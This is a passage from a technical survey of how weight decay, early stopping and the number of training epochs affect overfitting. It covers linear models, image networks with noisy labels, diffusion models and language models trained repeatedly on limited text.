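(The paper's expression has an extra factor of $D/p$, which must be a mistake, because the paper's formula for the case without random combinations leads to the version above.) With this penalty, the expected test error never rises as $p$ grows, for any $\theta$, noise level or number of examples.

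The table shows the size of the effect for 1,000 inputs, 500 examples, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, calculated with standard formulas for large models. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.25.

| Model size $p$ | Test error without a penalty | Best $\lambda$ | Test error with the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.44 | 2.3 | 1.22 |
| 250 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.18 |
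| 450 | 8.15 | 1.6 | 1.11 |
| 550 | 7.89 | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| 750 | 1.75 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

The penalty has a large effect near $p = 500$ and a much smaller one for the largest model. The best $\lambda$ also falls as the model grows, so comparing network sizes at a single $\lambda$ will penalise some of them too much or too little.

The theorem assumes independent inputs of equal variance, random combinations of them, a truly linear relation, and a $\lambda$ set to its exact best value. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues similarly proved that, with the best $\lambda$, adding training examples never increases the expected error. But they found a counterexample in which the noise differs between inputs. One input always has the label 1, while another, which occurs 2 per cent of the time, has a label of either +20 or −20 at random. Going from one training example to two raises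 the expected error of the best ridge regression from below 8.157 to above 8.179, because the same $\lambda$ must be used for both inputs.

*On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) relaxes the condition on the inputs, allowing them to have unequal variance if the true weights are random and equally spread over all directions. In this model, the error of the best ridge regression rises steadily with the number of parameters per example, without a peak, because more parameters must be learned from the same data. So removing the peak does not by itself make larger models better. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) cites a 2023 theorem by Patil and Du that rules out double and multiple descent for optimal ridge regression under general input covariance.

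The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues trained five-layer image networks of many widths on CIFAR-100 for a million steps each. They chose this task because it shows double descent even without added label noise. With little or no weight decay, test error peaked at an intermediate width. With the best weight decay for each width, test error was "largely monotonic", falling across almost the whole range of widths. The best amount of weight decay again varied with width.

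*The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) finds that, in very wide networks with a fixed random hidden layer, adding a weight penalty only increases the error once the signal-to-noise ratio is above a critical value. This agrees with Advani and Saxe's finding that large networks need no early stopping when the labels are clean enough.

A search over a narrow range of weight decay strengths $\lambda$ can settle on the wrong minimum, because test error in a network of fixed size can fall, rise and fall again as $\lambda$ increases. *Regularization-wise double descent* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) showed this in a five-layer network and a residual network, on CIFAR-10 with label noise and on CIFAR-100 without it. In linear regression, it happens because different parts of the model reach their best trade-off between bias and variance at different values of $\lambda$. Giving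 each part its own penalty removes the peak, and separate penalties for the two layers of a two-layer network did the same. This supports Bishop's 1995 advice to give each layer its own coefficient.

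## Noisy labels and the best time to stop

The usual argument for early stopping with noisy labels is that a network learns the patterns many examples share before it memorises individual wrong labels, so the best time to stop is before it fits every training label. Theory and experiments support this for many networks. However, in experiments published in 2026, large and deep image networks did best after they had memorised every random label.

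### Shared patterns before individual errors

A linear model shows why wrong labels take longer to fit. Its training set is a cluster of 100 nearly identical inputs, $x_i = c + 0.1\,u_i$, where $c$ and the $u_i$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Ninety of the labels are +1 and ten are wrongly −1. Under gradient flow on half the summed squared error, the average prediction approaches the average label at a rate of 100.01, while differences between predictions approach the differences between labels at a rate of only 0.01. The model therefore learns the average label, 0.8, about ten thousand times as fast as it learns the differences. If training stops after the model has learned the average but before it has learned the differences, the model predicts about 0.8 for all 100 inputs and so classifies even the ten mislabelled ones correctly.

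Fitting the wrong labels also takes large weights. Any two of these inputs are 0.14 apart, so a weight vector that outputs +1 for one and −1 for the other must have a length of at least 14.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, training only the weights into that layer. In their setting, the inputs form $K$ tight clusters, each belonging to a single class. The classes are numbers between −1 and 1 that lie at least $\delta$ apart, and at most a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in each cluster are wrong. The theorem requires

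$$\rho \le \frac{\delta}{8},$$

clusters that are tight and distinct enough, and a sufficiently wide network. (The required width depends on the clusters but not on the number of examples.) After a number of steps of order $K$ at most, gradient descent then gives the correct class for every input near a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples. The weights are still close to their starting values at that point. To fit even one wrong label, they would have to move a distance of at least order $\delta/\varepsilon_0$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the distance to a correctly labelled neighbour.

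The theorem allows a quarter of the labels to be wrong when there are two classes labelled −1 and +1, but less than 3 per cent when there are ten evenly spaced classes. Real networks can tolerate many more wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained a network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 handwritten digits after randomising up to half of the labels. With early stopping, its predictions matched the original labels of nearly all the training digits. After 200 epochs, it had fitted the random labels and did much worse on new digits.

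The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists early in training. It does not cover test error after the network has fitted the wrong labels, so it does not show whether later stopping points are worse.

### Two-layer networks that lose what they learned

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed training to interpolation and found that the network generalised worse at later points. In their main example, each label is a function of the input's component along a single direction, plus noise. The network averages the outputs of $m$ hidden units, each multiplied by its own output weight. If the initial size of the output weights does not depend on $m$, training has three phases.

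1. The network learns the relevant direction, in a time that does not depend on its width. Training and test error fall together.
2. Until a time of order $m$, training error falls slowly and test error stays roughly constant while the output weights grow.
3. The network then fits the noise. Training error falls to zero, test error rises, and the hidden units lose their alignment with the relevant direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

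The delay comes from the output weights, whose total size limits the network's capacity, as in the ReLU networks that Neyshabur and colleagues analysed. The network can fit noise only once the average output weight is of order $\sqrt{m}$, and growing to that size takes much longer than learning the direction. The best time to stop is therefore at the end of the first phase, in which the network learns the direction, and larger networks start to overfit later. If the output weights start at order $\sqrt{m}$, the network partly or wholly skips the first phase and generalises poorly.

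In this comparison, the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the larger networks also have more data. The three phases come from a statistical physics approximation that agreed well with simulations of actual networks. Montanari and Urbani rigorously proved a weaker result, that overfitting cannot begin before a time of order $m^{1/4}$. For 10,000 hidden units, this bound is 10, whereas the approximation gives 10,000, both up to constant factors.

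Random noise in the weight updates can also make test error rise late in training, even when the labels are correct. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, found that test error fell and then rose under these conditions in linear regression.

### Test error that falls twice

Test error sometimes falls, rises and falls again during a single training run. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported this effect, called epoch-wise double descent, in *Deep Double Descent*. They suggested that longer training raises a network's effective complexity, so test error passes through the same peak during a long run as it does when the network is made larger.

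Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explain it by features that the network learns at different speeds. In linear regression with many more examples than weights, each feature contributes approximately

$$A\,e^{-2rt} + N\big(1-e^{-rt}\big)^2$$

to the test error, where $A$ is the strength of its signal, $r$ is the speed at which training fits it, and $N = \sigma^2/n$ is the effect of label noise. Each contribution is U-shaped, but the sum can have several minima, as in the linear networks that Baldi and Chauvin studied. The table shows two features with $A = 2$ and $N = 1$, one with speed 1 and the other with speed 0.001.

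| Time | Error from the fast feature | Error from the slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.97 | 2.97 |
| 1,100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A short patience would stop this run near the first minimum, at 2.66, and miss the better one at 1.67. Even the better minimum is higher than it could be, because the fast feature has already fitted its noise by then. If the slow feature had a step size 1,000 times as large, both curves would reach their minimum at the same time and the total would fall to 1.33.

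Heckel and Yilmaz tried this remedy on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent random labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, the last layer learned fastest, and giving it a smaller step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In an 18-layer residual network, a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. Variance in the five-layer network rose throughout training, whereas in studies of network size it rises and then falls, so the two kinds of double descent probably have different causes. Their theorem for two-layer networks is weaker evidence, since it gives only an upper bound on the error and requires a width that grows as the tenth power of the number of examples.

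Another experiment points to slowly learned features. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) removed the directions in which the CIFAR-10 images varied least. When 100 or fewer directions were left, double descent disappeared, even though 20 per cent of the labels were still random.

The effect also depends on the noise level and the width of the network. In the same paper's experiments with an 18-layer residual network, it never appeared with less than 2.5 per cent random labels, while at 10 per cent it was strong in wide networks and nearly absent in narrow ones. At 20 per cent noise, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found it only in networks wide enough to interpolate, though the runs ended after 4,000 epochs and narrower networks might show it later. Ordinary early stopping still finds the best point unless the second fall goes below the first minimum,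 in which case the patience has to be long enough for training to continue past the rise.

### Random labels on 1,400 automobiles

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested whether label noise makes early stopping necessary. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 correctly labelled cats, 2,800 correctly labelled dogs, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Since nothing in an automobile image predicts its label, a network can only memorise the label. They measured the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the share of training automobiles that the network misclassified.

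The experiments compared a convolutional network with a fixed random first layer, a trained two-layer network, networks with four and six layers, and two residual networks. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trainable parameters per image. The fully trained networks ran for 1,500 epochs, or 82,500 updates, with squared loss, momentum of 0.9 and a constant step size. Training used no weight decay or data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The results are averages over about 30 random starts.

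The test error of the fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower ones eventually rose as they memorised the automobiles, as the usual argument predicts. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had classified every automobile according to its training label, and their test error hardly rose afterwards.

Automobiles look different from cats and dogs, so a network might memorise them without affecting its other predictions. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs. About half of the random labels were right by chance, so roughly 10 per cent of all labels were wrong. At the two larger sizes, the deep networks again did best after memorising every random label, although a few then got visibly worse.

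The result also held under a more typical training recipe, with cross-entropy loss, augmentation and a decaying step size. The test error of networks with about 2.7 million parameters levelled off and stayed nearly constant, in most cases for 2,000 epochs. In further tests on a residual network, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the training set from 1,536 to 9,216 images, the batch size from 128 to 1,024, and the share of random labels from zero to 80 per cent. The final test error varied widely across these settings, but in each run it was close to the lowest value reached.

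These networks had memorised the random labels without fitting them exactly, because a correct classification only needs an output with the right sign. The squared loss was still above zero and falling when training ended, so test error could still rise with further training. The shallow and deep networks also differed in more than depth, because the deep ones used batch normalisation and the two shallowest did not. Without weight decay, the effective step size of normalised layers shrinks during training, which may slow late overfitting.

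Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesise that large, deep networks with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping in image classification, even with many random labels. Their evidence covers two classes and fewer than 10,000 images. Heckel and Yilmaz trained an 18-layer residual network on the full ten-class dataset with 20 per cent random labels and saw test error clearly rise, so the hypothesis may not hold for image classification in general.

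### A kernel model with three regimes

To show that training to interpolation can be optimal despite random labels, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed kernel methods, which have exact formulas for the error over time. A kernel method predicts the label of a new input by comparing it with every training input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,k(x_i, x).$$

Training adjusts the coefficients $a_i$ but keeps the similarity measure $k$ fixed. In the model, the inputs are random points in $d$ dimensions. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels follow a linear rule, which assigns each label by which side of a plane the input lies on, and the rest are random.

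When $n$ and $d$ are both large, the similarities between training inputs are effectively

$$K \approx \mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^\top}{d} + \mu_\star^2\,I.$$

The term with $XX^\top$ is a linear model, which can learn the rule. The term with $I$ compares each example only with itself, so the method can use it to fit a random label on one training example with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs.

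After training to interpolation, the predictions for new inputs are the same as those of ridge regression on the linear part alone, with coefficient

$$b = \frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}.$$

The kernel thus has a built-in ridge penalty, even though the loss has no penalty and the method fits every training label exactly. The best value of $b$ is the ratio of the label variance that a linear function cannot explain to the variance that it can:

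$$b_c = \frac{1-a^2}{a^2}, \qquad a = (1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

This is 0.57 with no random labels, 1.45 with 20 per cent and 5.28 with 50 per cent. It is above zero even for clean labels because a linear function cannot reproduce labels of exactly −1 and +1. The table gives the three regimes for 20 per cent random labels.

| Built-in penalty $b$ | Best time to stop | Test error at interpolation |
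|---|---|---|
| Below 1.45 | Before interpolation | Higher than at the best stopping time |
| Exactly 1.45 | At interpolation | Lowest for any kernel in the family and any stopping time |
| Above 1.45 | At interpolation | Lowest for that kernel, but higher than at $b = 1.45$ |

Early stopping supplies some of the missing regularisation when the built-in penalty is too weak. If the penalty is already strong enough, stopping early only shrinks the solution further and raises the error. Stark and Steinberger found the same pattern with an explicit ridge penalty. In the kernel model, adding an explicit penalty can raise a weak built-in one to exactly $b_c$, and early stopping comes close to the error this gives but never reaches it.

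The threshold $b_c$ does not depend on the number of examples per input dimension or on the size of the starting coefficients. For a kernel with $b = 1.89$, stopping early helps only if more than 26 per cent of the labels are random, and the gain is typically a few tenths of a percentage point. The analysis assumes that the rule is equally likely to point in any direction. The threshold could differ if the signal were concentrated in the directions where the inputs vary most.

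Kernels showed a similar contrast on real images. On 3,072 CIFAR-10 images with randomly labelled automobiles, some settings of a standard kernel needed early stopping and others did not. However, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová chose the settings to illustrate this contrast, and a kernel that needed no early stopping did not necessarily have the lowest error.

The model does not explain why large, deep networks behave this way. Its similarity measure is fixed, whereas a network learns features during training. Nobody has shown that these networks develop a similar balance between learning the rule and memorising random labels, or why greater depth and size would lead to it.

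### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, using a network trained to remove noise added to real images. In these models, memorisation means reproducing training images instead of generating new ones, and it can happen without any wrong labels.

Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, argue that a diffusion model cannot fit its training set closely and still generalise. In linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent selects a solution with small weights. It cannot do this in their linear model of denoising, because the added noise spreads the inputs over every direction and leaves only one best denoiser for the training set. In directions where the training images do not vary, that denoiser removes all variation as noise, including real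 variation in new images. The resulting error becomes very large at low noise levels.

They also proved, for any network architecture, that training and test error can both be very small only if the number of examples grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data. But the explicit bound is loose. For images of 3,072 numbers and a typical lowest noise setting of $10^{-5}$, it requires less than one example. Their experiments are better evidence for realistic sizes. When they trained image models on part of CIFAR-10 to convergence, test error fell and then rose as the models grew, with no second descent. When they stopped training early, test error did not rise with model size.

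Early stopping works because memorisation starts late in training. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) finds that a model begins to generate good new images before it begins to memorise, and that the gap between the two times widens as the training set grows. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found that the time at which image and language diffusion models start to memorise is proportional to the number of training examples, and they recommend scaling the stopping time in the same way. For instance, if a model starts to memorise 1,000 images after 20,000 steps, it would start to memorise a million after about 20 million steps. At a fixed batch size, both correspond to the same number of epochs.

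*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) also found this proportionality and concludes that large diffusion models rarely memorise because doing so would take an impractical amount of training. On the same data, larger models started to memorise sooner but produced better images. A stopping time chosen for a small diffusion model may therefore be too late for a larger one trained on the same images. Montanari and Urbani instead found that larger networks overfit later, but in their analysis the training set grew with the network. Larger step sizes delayed memorisation in the diffusion models and improved their best image quality.

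## Language models trained repeatedly on limited text

Language models overtrain when they see the same text many times, but hardly at all when they see each piece once. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that spending on training computation grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by only about 3 per cent, so repetition matters more each year. When text is repeated, choosing the number of epochs is a form of early stopping, and the best weight decay can be about 30 times the usual value.

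### Why a single pass hardly overtrains

Most language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Their loss, measured in nats, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability they assign to the token that comes next. A loss of 3.5 nats corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{3.5} \approx 33$, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely tokens.

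During a single pass, the weights $w_t$ depend only on earlier mini-batches, so the next batch $B_t$ is new to them. If $R(w)$ is the generalisation error, then on average over the choice of batch

$$E\big[L_{B_t}(w_t)\big] = R(w_t), \qquad E\big[\nabla L_{B_t}(w_t)\big] = \nabla R(w_t).$$

Each update is therefore a noisy gradient descent step on the generalisation error itself. Noise or too large a step size can still raise the error, but training cannot improve the fit to old examples while worsening the fit to new ones. From the second epoch on, the weights already depend on the batch, so both equations fail and the gradient also reflects chance features of the training text.

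In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) confirmed this with artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model can reach on new samples. When they trained repeatedly on 2 million tokens, training loss fell far below that limit, which requires memorisation, and validation loss rose after its minimum. In an otherwise identical run with abundant text, validation loss rose by at most 0.004 nats.

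Validation loss can rise by a large amount on real text. Shin and Kim trained a model with 336 million parameters on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text at a constant step size. Validation loss was lowest after 4.4 epochs, at 4.91 nats, and judging from their figures, it was about 2.5 nats higher after 22 epochs.

### The number of epochs as a stopping time

Choosing the number of epochs by validation loss is a form of early stopping, whether the candidates are checkpoints from one run or separately trained models. Kim and colleagues trained a new model for each number of epochs and lowered the step size to zero by the end of every run. This keeps leftover noise out of the comparison but requires more training. Trying 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 epochs takes 127 epochs in total, compared with 64 for a single run.

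The best number of epochs varies a lot between set-ups. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found that held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs for a model of fixed size trained on 10 to 100 million tokens. Larger models reached this minimum sooner. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, found that a 600-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens began to overtrain only after about 28 epochs.

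Validation loss may also be the wrong measure for choosing when to stop training. In the run by Gao and colleagues, scores on two benchmarks of everyday reasoning began to fall only after about 84 epochs, three times as many as validation loss took to start rising. Kim and colleagues likewise found that benchmark performance held up for about twice as many epochs as validation loss did. Maas and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem in speech recognition, where the loss on held-out frames was a poor guide to the word error rate.

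### Tuning weight decay together with epochs

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only about 200 million tokens of web text. A common rule for single-pass training is 20 tokens per parameter, which would make the largest model 140 times too big for its text. The researchers used AdamW and at first kept weight decay at the usual 0.1, tuning only the step size and the number of epochs.

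With weight decay at 0.1, making the model nearly ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did about 0.02 nats worse than the 600-million one. Repeat runs of a 300-million model had a standard deviation of 0.008 nats, so a single difference of this size would mean little, but the larger model did worse at all four text budgets, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Size may not be the only cause, because a preset in the training software gave the larger model 16 layers and the smaller one 24.

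They then tuned weight decay, step size and number of epochs together for each model, changing one setting at a time until no neighbouring value gave a lower loss.

| Parameters | Best epochs at decay 0.1 | Best epochs, all settings tuned | Best step size | Best decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
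| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

With these settings, loss fell steadily with size, roughly as

$$3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The 300-million model reached 3.57, while the best model of any size with decay at 0.1 reached about 3.75. Kim and colleagues relate the steady fall to the theory that optimal L2 regularisation removes double descent in linear models.

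The settings did not carry over from one model size to another. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's weight decay of 0.8 for every model, loss no longer fell steadily with size. Loss levelled off much sooner when they fixed the number of epochs at 16.

Stronger decay delayed overtraining, doubling the best number of epochs at every size. It did not prevent overtraining, since doubling the epochs again brought no further improvement at the chosen decay and step size. In Stark and Steinberger's linear model, by contrast, stopping early can only do harm once the penalty is at its best value.

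The best decay also depends on how much text there is. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it fell as they added text and stayed near 0.8 when text and model size grew in proportion. Small models can also need strong decay. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 30 million parameters needed a decay of up to 1.6 when its text was repeated many times.

### The memory of these runs

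Under AdamW, the weights are a moving average of past updates with a timescale of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Kim and colleagues trained on 209 million tokens in batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 262,144 tokens per step, so an epoch was about 800 steps. The table uses the highest step size in each run.

| Run | Steps in the run | Memory, in steps | Memory, in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million, $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 6,400 | 10,000 | 12.5 |
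| 150 million, tuned | 12,800 | 417 | 0.52 |
| 300 million, tuned | 12,800 | 208 | 0.26 |
| 600 million and 1.4 billion, tuned | 6,400 | 313 | 0.39 |

With the default weight decay, updates fade over a period longer than the training run. The step size falls along a cosine curve and averages half its peak, so the earliest updates retain $e^{-0.32}$, or 73 per cent, of their original size when training ends. In the tuned 300-million-parameter run, they retain less than one part in a trillion.

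In the tuned run, updates persist longer in the weights as the step size falls. An update made about 3,500 steps (4.4 epochs) before the end still has 37 per cent of its original size in the final weights, while updates from the first 60 per cent of the run have less than 5 per cent. The final model is therefore mostly an average over the last several of its 16 training epochs.

Kim and colleagues compared the loss curves of two 300-million-parameter models trained with different amounts of weight decay. With strong decay, loss fell much more slowly at first, then dropped rapidly near the end and finished lower. Halfway through training, the weaker decay would have looked like the better choice.

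The memory of the tuned models stays between a quarter and half of an epoch, although the best $\lambda$ quadruples from the smallest model to the largest. Much of the increase in $\lambda$ offsets a smaller step size, which agrees with Wang and Aitchison's finding that the best memory hardly changes with width. But $\lambda$ also limits how large the weights can grow, and raising it from 0.1 to 3.2 lowers that limit by a factor of 32. These experiments do not separate the benefit of a shorter memory from that of smaller weights.

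### Why ensemble members need less regularisation

An ensemble is a group of models trained independently whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of models that saw the same text but differed in their starting weights and the order of the text. For squared error, the expected error of an ensemble of $K$ models is

$$C + \frac{S-C}{K},$$

where $S$ is the expected squared error of one model and $C$ is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between models. Errors that they share remain, whether these come from too weak a fit or from accidents of the common text. For the cross-entropy loss of language models, the $1/K$ rule is approximate.

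A model used alone needs enough regularisation to keep both parts small. In a large ensemble, averaging already removes most of $S-C$, so less regularisation is better if that lowers $C$. Kim and colleagues found that ensemble members generally worked best with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that suited a single model. The only exception was the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, for which halving the weight decay did not help.

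For 300-million-parameter models with the usual tuning, the reported loss was 3.57 for a single model, and the estimated loss was 3.34 for an ensemble of unlimited size. With longer training and weaker weight decay, the single-model loss was 3.71 and the ensemble estimate was 3.27. The rows below for two, three and eight members are calculated from these figures using the $1/K$ rule.

| Members | Tuned to do well alone | Twice the epochs, half the decay |
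|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| no limit | 3.34 | 3.27 |

Someone choosing by a single model's validation loss would reject the second recipe, although it is better for any ensemble of more than about three models. The rule seems accurate here, because an eight-member ensemble trained with the second recipe had a measured loss of 3.32.

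Yang and colleagues derived how the best stopping time depends on the number of members in a linear model on random features. They assumed labels without noise and as many parameters as examples, the size at which overtraining is worst. Late in training, the variance between members grows like $\sqrt{t}$, while the error they share approaches a limit $C_\infty$. If the true coefficients are larger in steep directions than in flat ones, the ensemble's error is approximately

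$$C_\infty + \frac{J}{\sqrt{t}} + \frac{H\sqrt{t}}{K},$$

with positive constants $J$ and $H$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $t = JK/H$, so twice as many members should train for twice as long. If the true coefficients are equal in all directions, the best time grows only like $K^{2/3}$. If they are larger in flat directions, it stays bounded however many members there are.

Their language-model experiments show the same general trend. With averaging, validation loss reached its minimum later and rose less afterwards. On 100 million tokens, four models together had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width trained with the same total computation.

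An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the real text and text generated by members of an eight-model ensemble. It reached a loss of 3.36, close to that of the ensemble itself. Its best weight decay fell back to 0.1, even though the real text still appeared 16 times. Generated text made up nine-tenths of what the model trained on, and each piece of it appeared at most about three times. This supports the view that strong decay is mainly a remedy for repetition.

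### The cost of each repetition

A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts loss from model size and the amount of text. An earlier law for repeated text, by Muennighoff and colleagues, treats each repetition as worth less than the one before, but never as harmful. It therefore cannot describe a rise in loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting. For a model with $N$ parameters that sees $U$ tokens once and then $r$ more times, the simplest version is

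$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+r)\big)^\beta} + P\,r\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

In the third term, repeated text counts as if it were new. The last term is the cost of repeating it, which is higher for large models and small amounts of text. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best number of epochs:

$$1+r = \left(\frac{\beta B\,U^{1-\beta}}{P N}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

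The law thus implies that larger models should stop sooner, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion tokens for up to 16 epochs. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient $P$ by about 70 per cent. If $\beta$ were 0.3 and the other coefficients stayed the same, the best number of epochs would increase by a factor of about 2.5, similar to the doubling in Kim and colleagues' experiments. A version of the formula with more parameters fits better and shows that each further repetition does more damage than the last.

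The other coefficients do change. In a single pass, a decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every computing budget. Strong decay therefore gives a lower loss only once there is enough computation to repeat the text or train a larger model. For 250 million tokens, the predicted crossover is at about $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.

To test the prediction, Lovelace and colleagues trained models with the size and number of epochs that were best for each weight decay according to the fitted law. At about three times the crossover budget, these were 3 billion parameters and two epochs for a decay of 0.1, and 1 billion parameters and six epochs for a decay of 1.0. The stronger decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, against 23.1 for the weaker, a difference in loss of 0.13 nats. With 500 million tokens and a budget near the crossover, the weaker decay was slightly better, at 18.5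 against 18.8.

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that weight decay brought little benefit in one epoch but helped in long runs over repeated text. Gao and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.1 did not stop overfitting over 120 epochs, and that increasing it to 0.5 raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.8 to 50.0 per cent. Results improved up to 0.5, the largest value they tried, so the best value may be higher. Because their step size was small, even a decay of 0.5 left a memory of 19 epochs.

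### Diffusion models and corrupted inputs

Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next token. Several groups had reported that they make better use of repeated text than ordinary language models do. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, asked how much of this advantage came from too little weight decay in the ordinary models. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens.

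| Model | Loss with decay 0.1 | Loss with strong decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With strong decay, the next-token model did better than the diffusion model did with a decay of 0.1, and most of the gap between the two disappeared. The diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the remaining difference of 0.06 does not show that the next-token model is better. The diffusion model only had its decay changed, while the next-token model also had its epochs and step size retuned, so its improvement from 3.88 to 3.42 is not due to decay alone.

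Gao and colleagues traced the diffusion models' advantage to the masked inputs. When they masked the inputs of an ordinary next-token model in the same way, its validation loss was nearly identical to that of a full diffusion model. Xu and colleagues turned masking into a separate regulariser, which they call masked-input regularisation. It adds a second loss on a masked copy $\tilde x$ of each sequence $x$:

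$$L(x) + c\,L(\tilde x),$$

where $c$ sets the strength. The model still predicts the next token and works as usual after training, although each training step takes more computation.

Masking lowered the loss when added to strong weight decay, at all five model sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and for all five random seeds at each size. The loss fell by about 0.006 nats for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest, from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that this improvement is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much unique text. Weight decay evidently leaves some overfitting that another regulariser can remove.

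Shin and Kim studied a related method that replaces 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, and measured its effect at the minimum of validation loss and at the end of a long run. On Korean web text, it lowered the final loss by 0.93 nats but the minimum by only 0.06, which is within the variation between runs. Early stopping would have achieved nearly all of the benefit. Random replacement helps little at the minimum because it biases predictions towards the average frequencies of tokens from the start of training, while its reduction in memorisation matters only once the model has begun to memorise.

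Diffusion models do eventually overtrain as well. Ni and colleagues fitted the number of epochs at which their validation loss turns up and found it roughly proportional to

$$\frac{U^{0.39}}{N^{0.55}}.$$

Doubling the text would allow about 31 per cent more epochs, and doubling the model about 32 per cent fewer.

### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model further after its initial training, a step called fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weight decay that gives the lowest validation loss in initial training also gives the best model after fine-tuning. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and safe behaviour.

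With 20 tokens per parameter, validation loss was lowest at a weight decay between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model. Lovelace and colleagues found that 1.0 was worse than 0.1 in a single pass, but they compared many smaller models and kept the step size fixed. After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, a decay of 1.0 was best for every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

The mismatch between validation loss and performance after fine-tuning was clearer for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Validation loss was lowest at a weight decay of 0.1 (2.609), rising to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. After fine-tuning, however, the model trained with 0.3 performed best, and those trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the one trained with 0.1.

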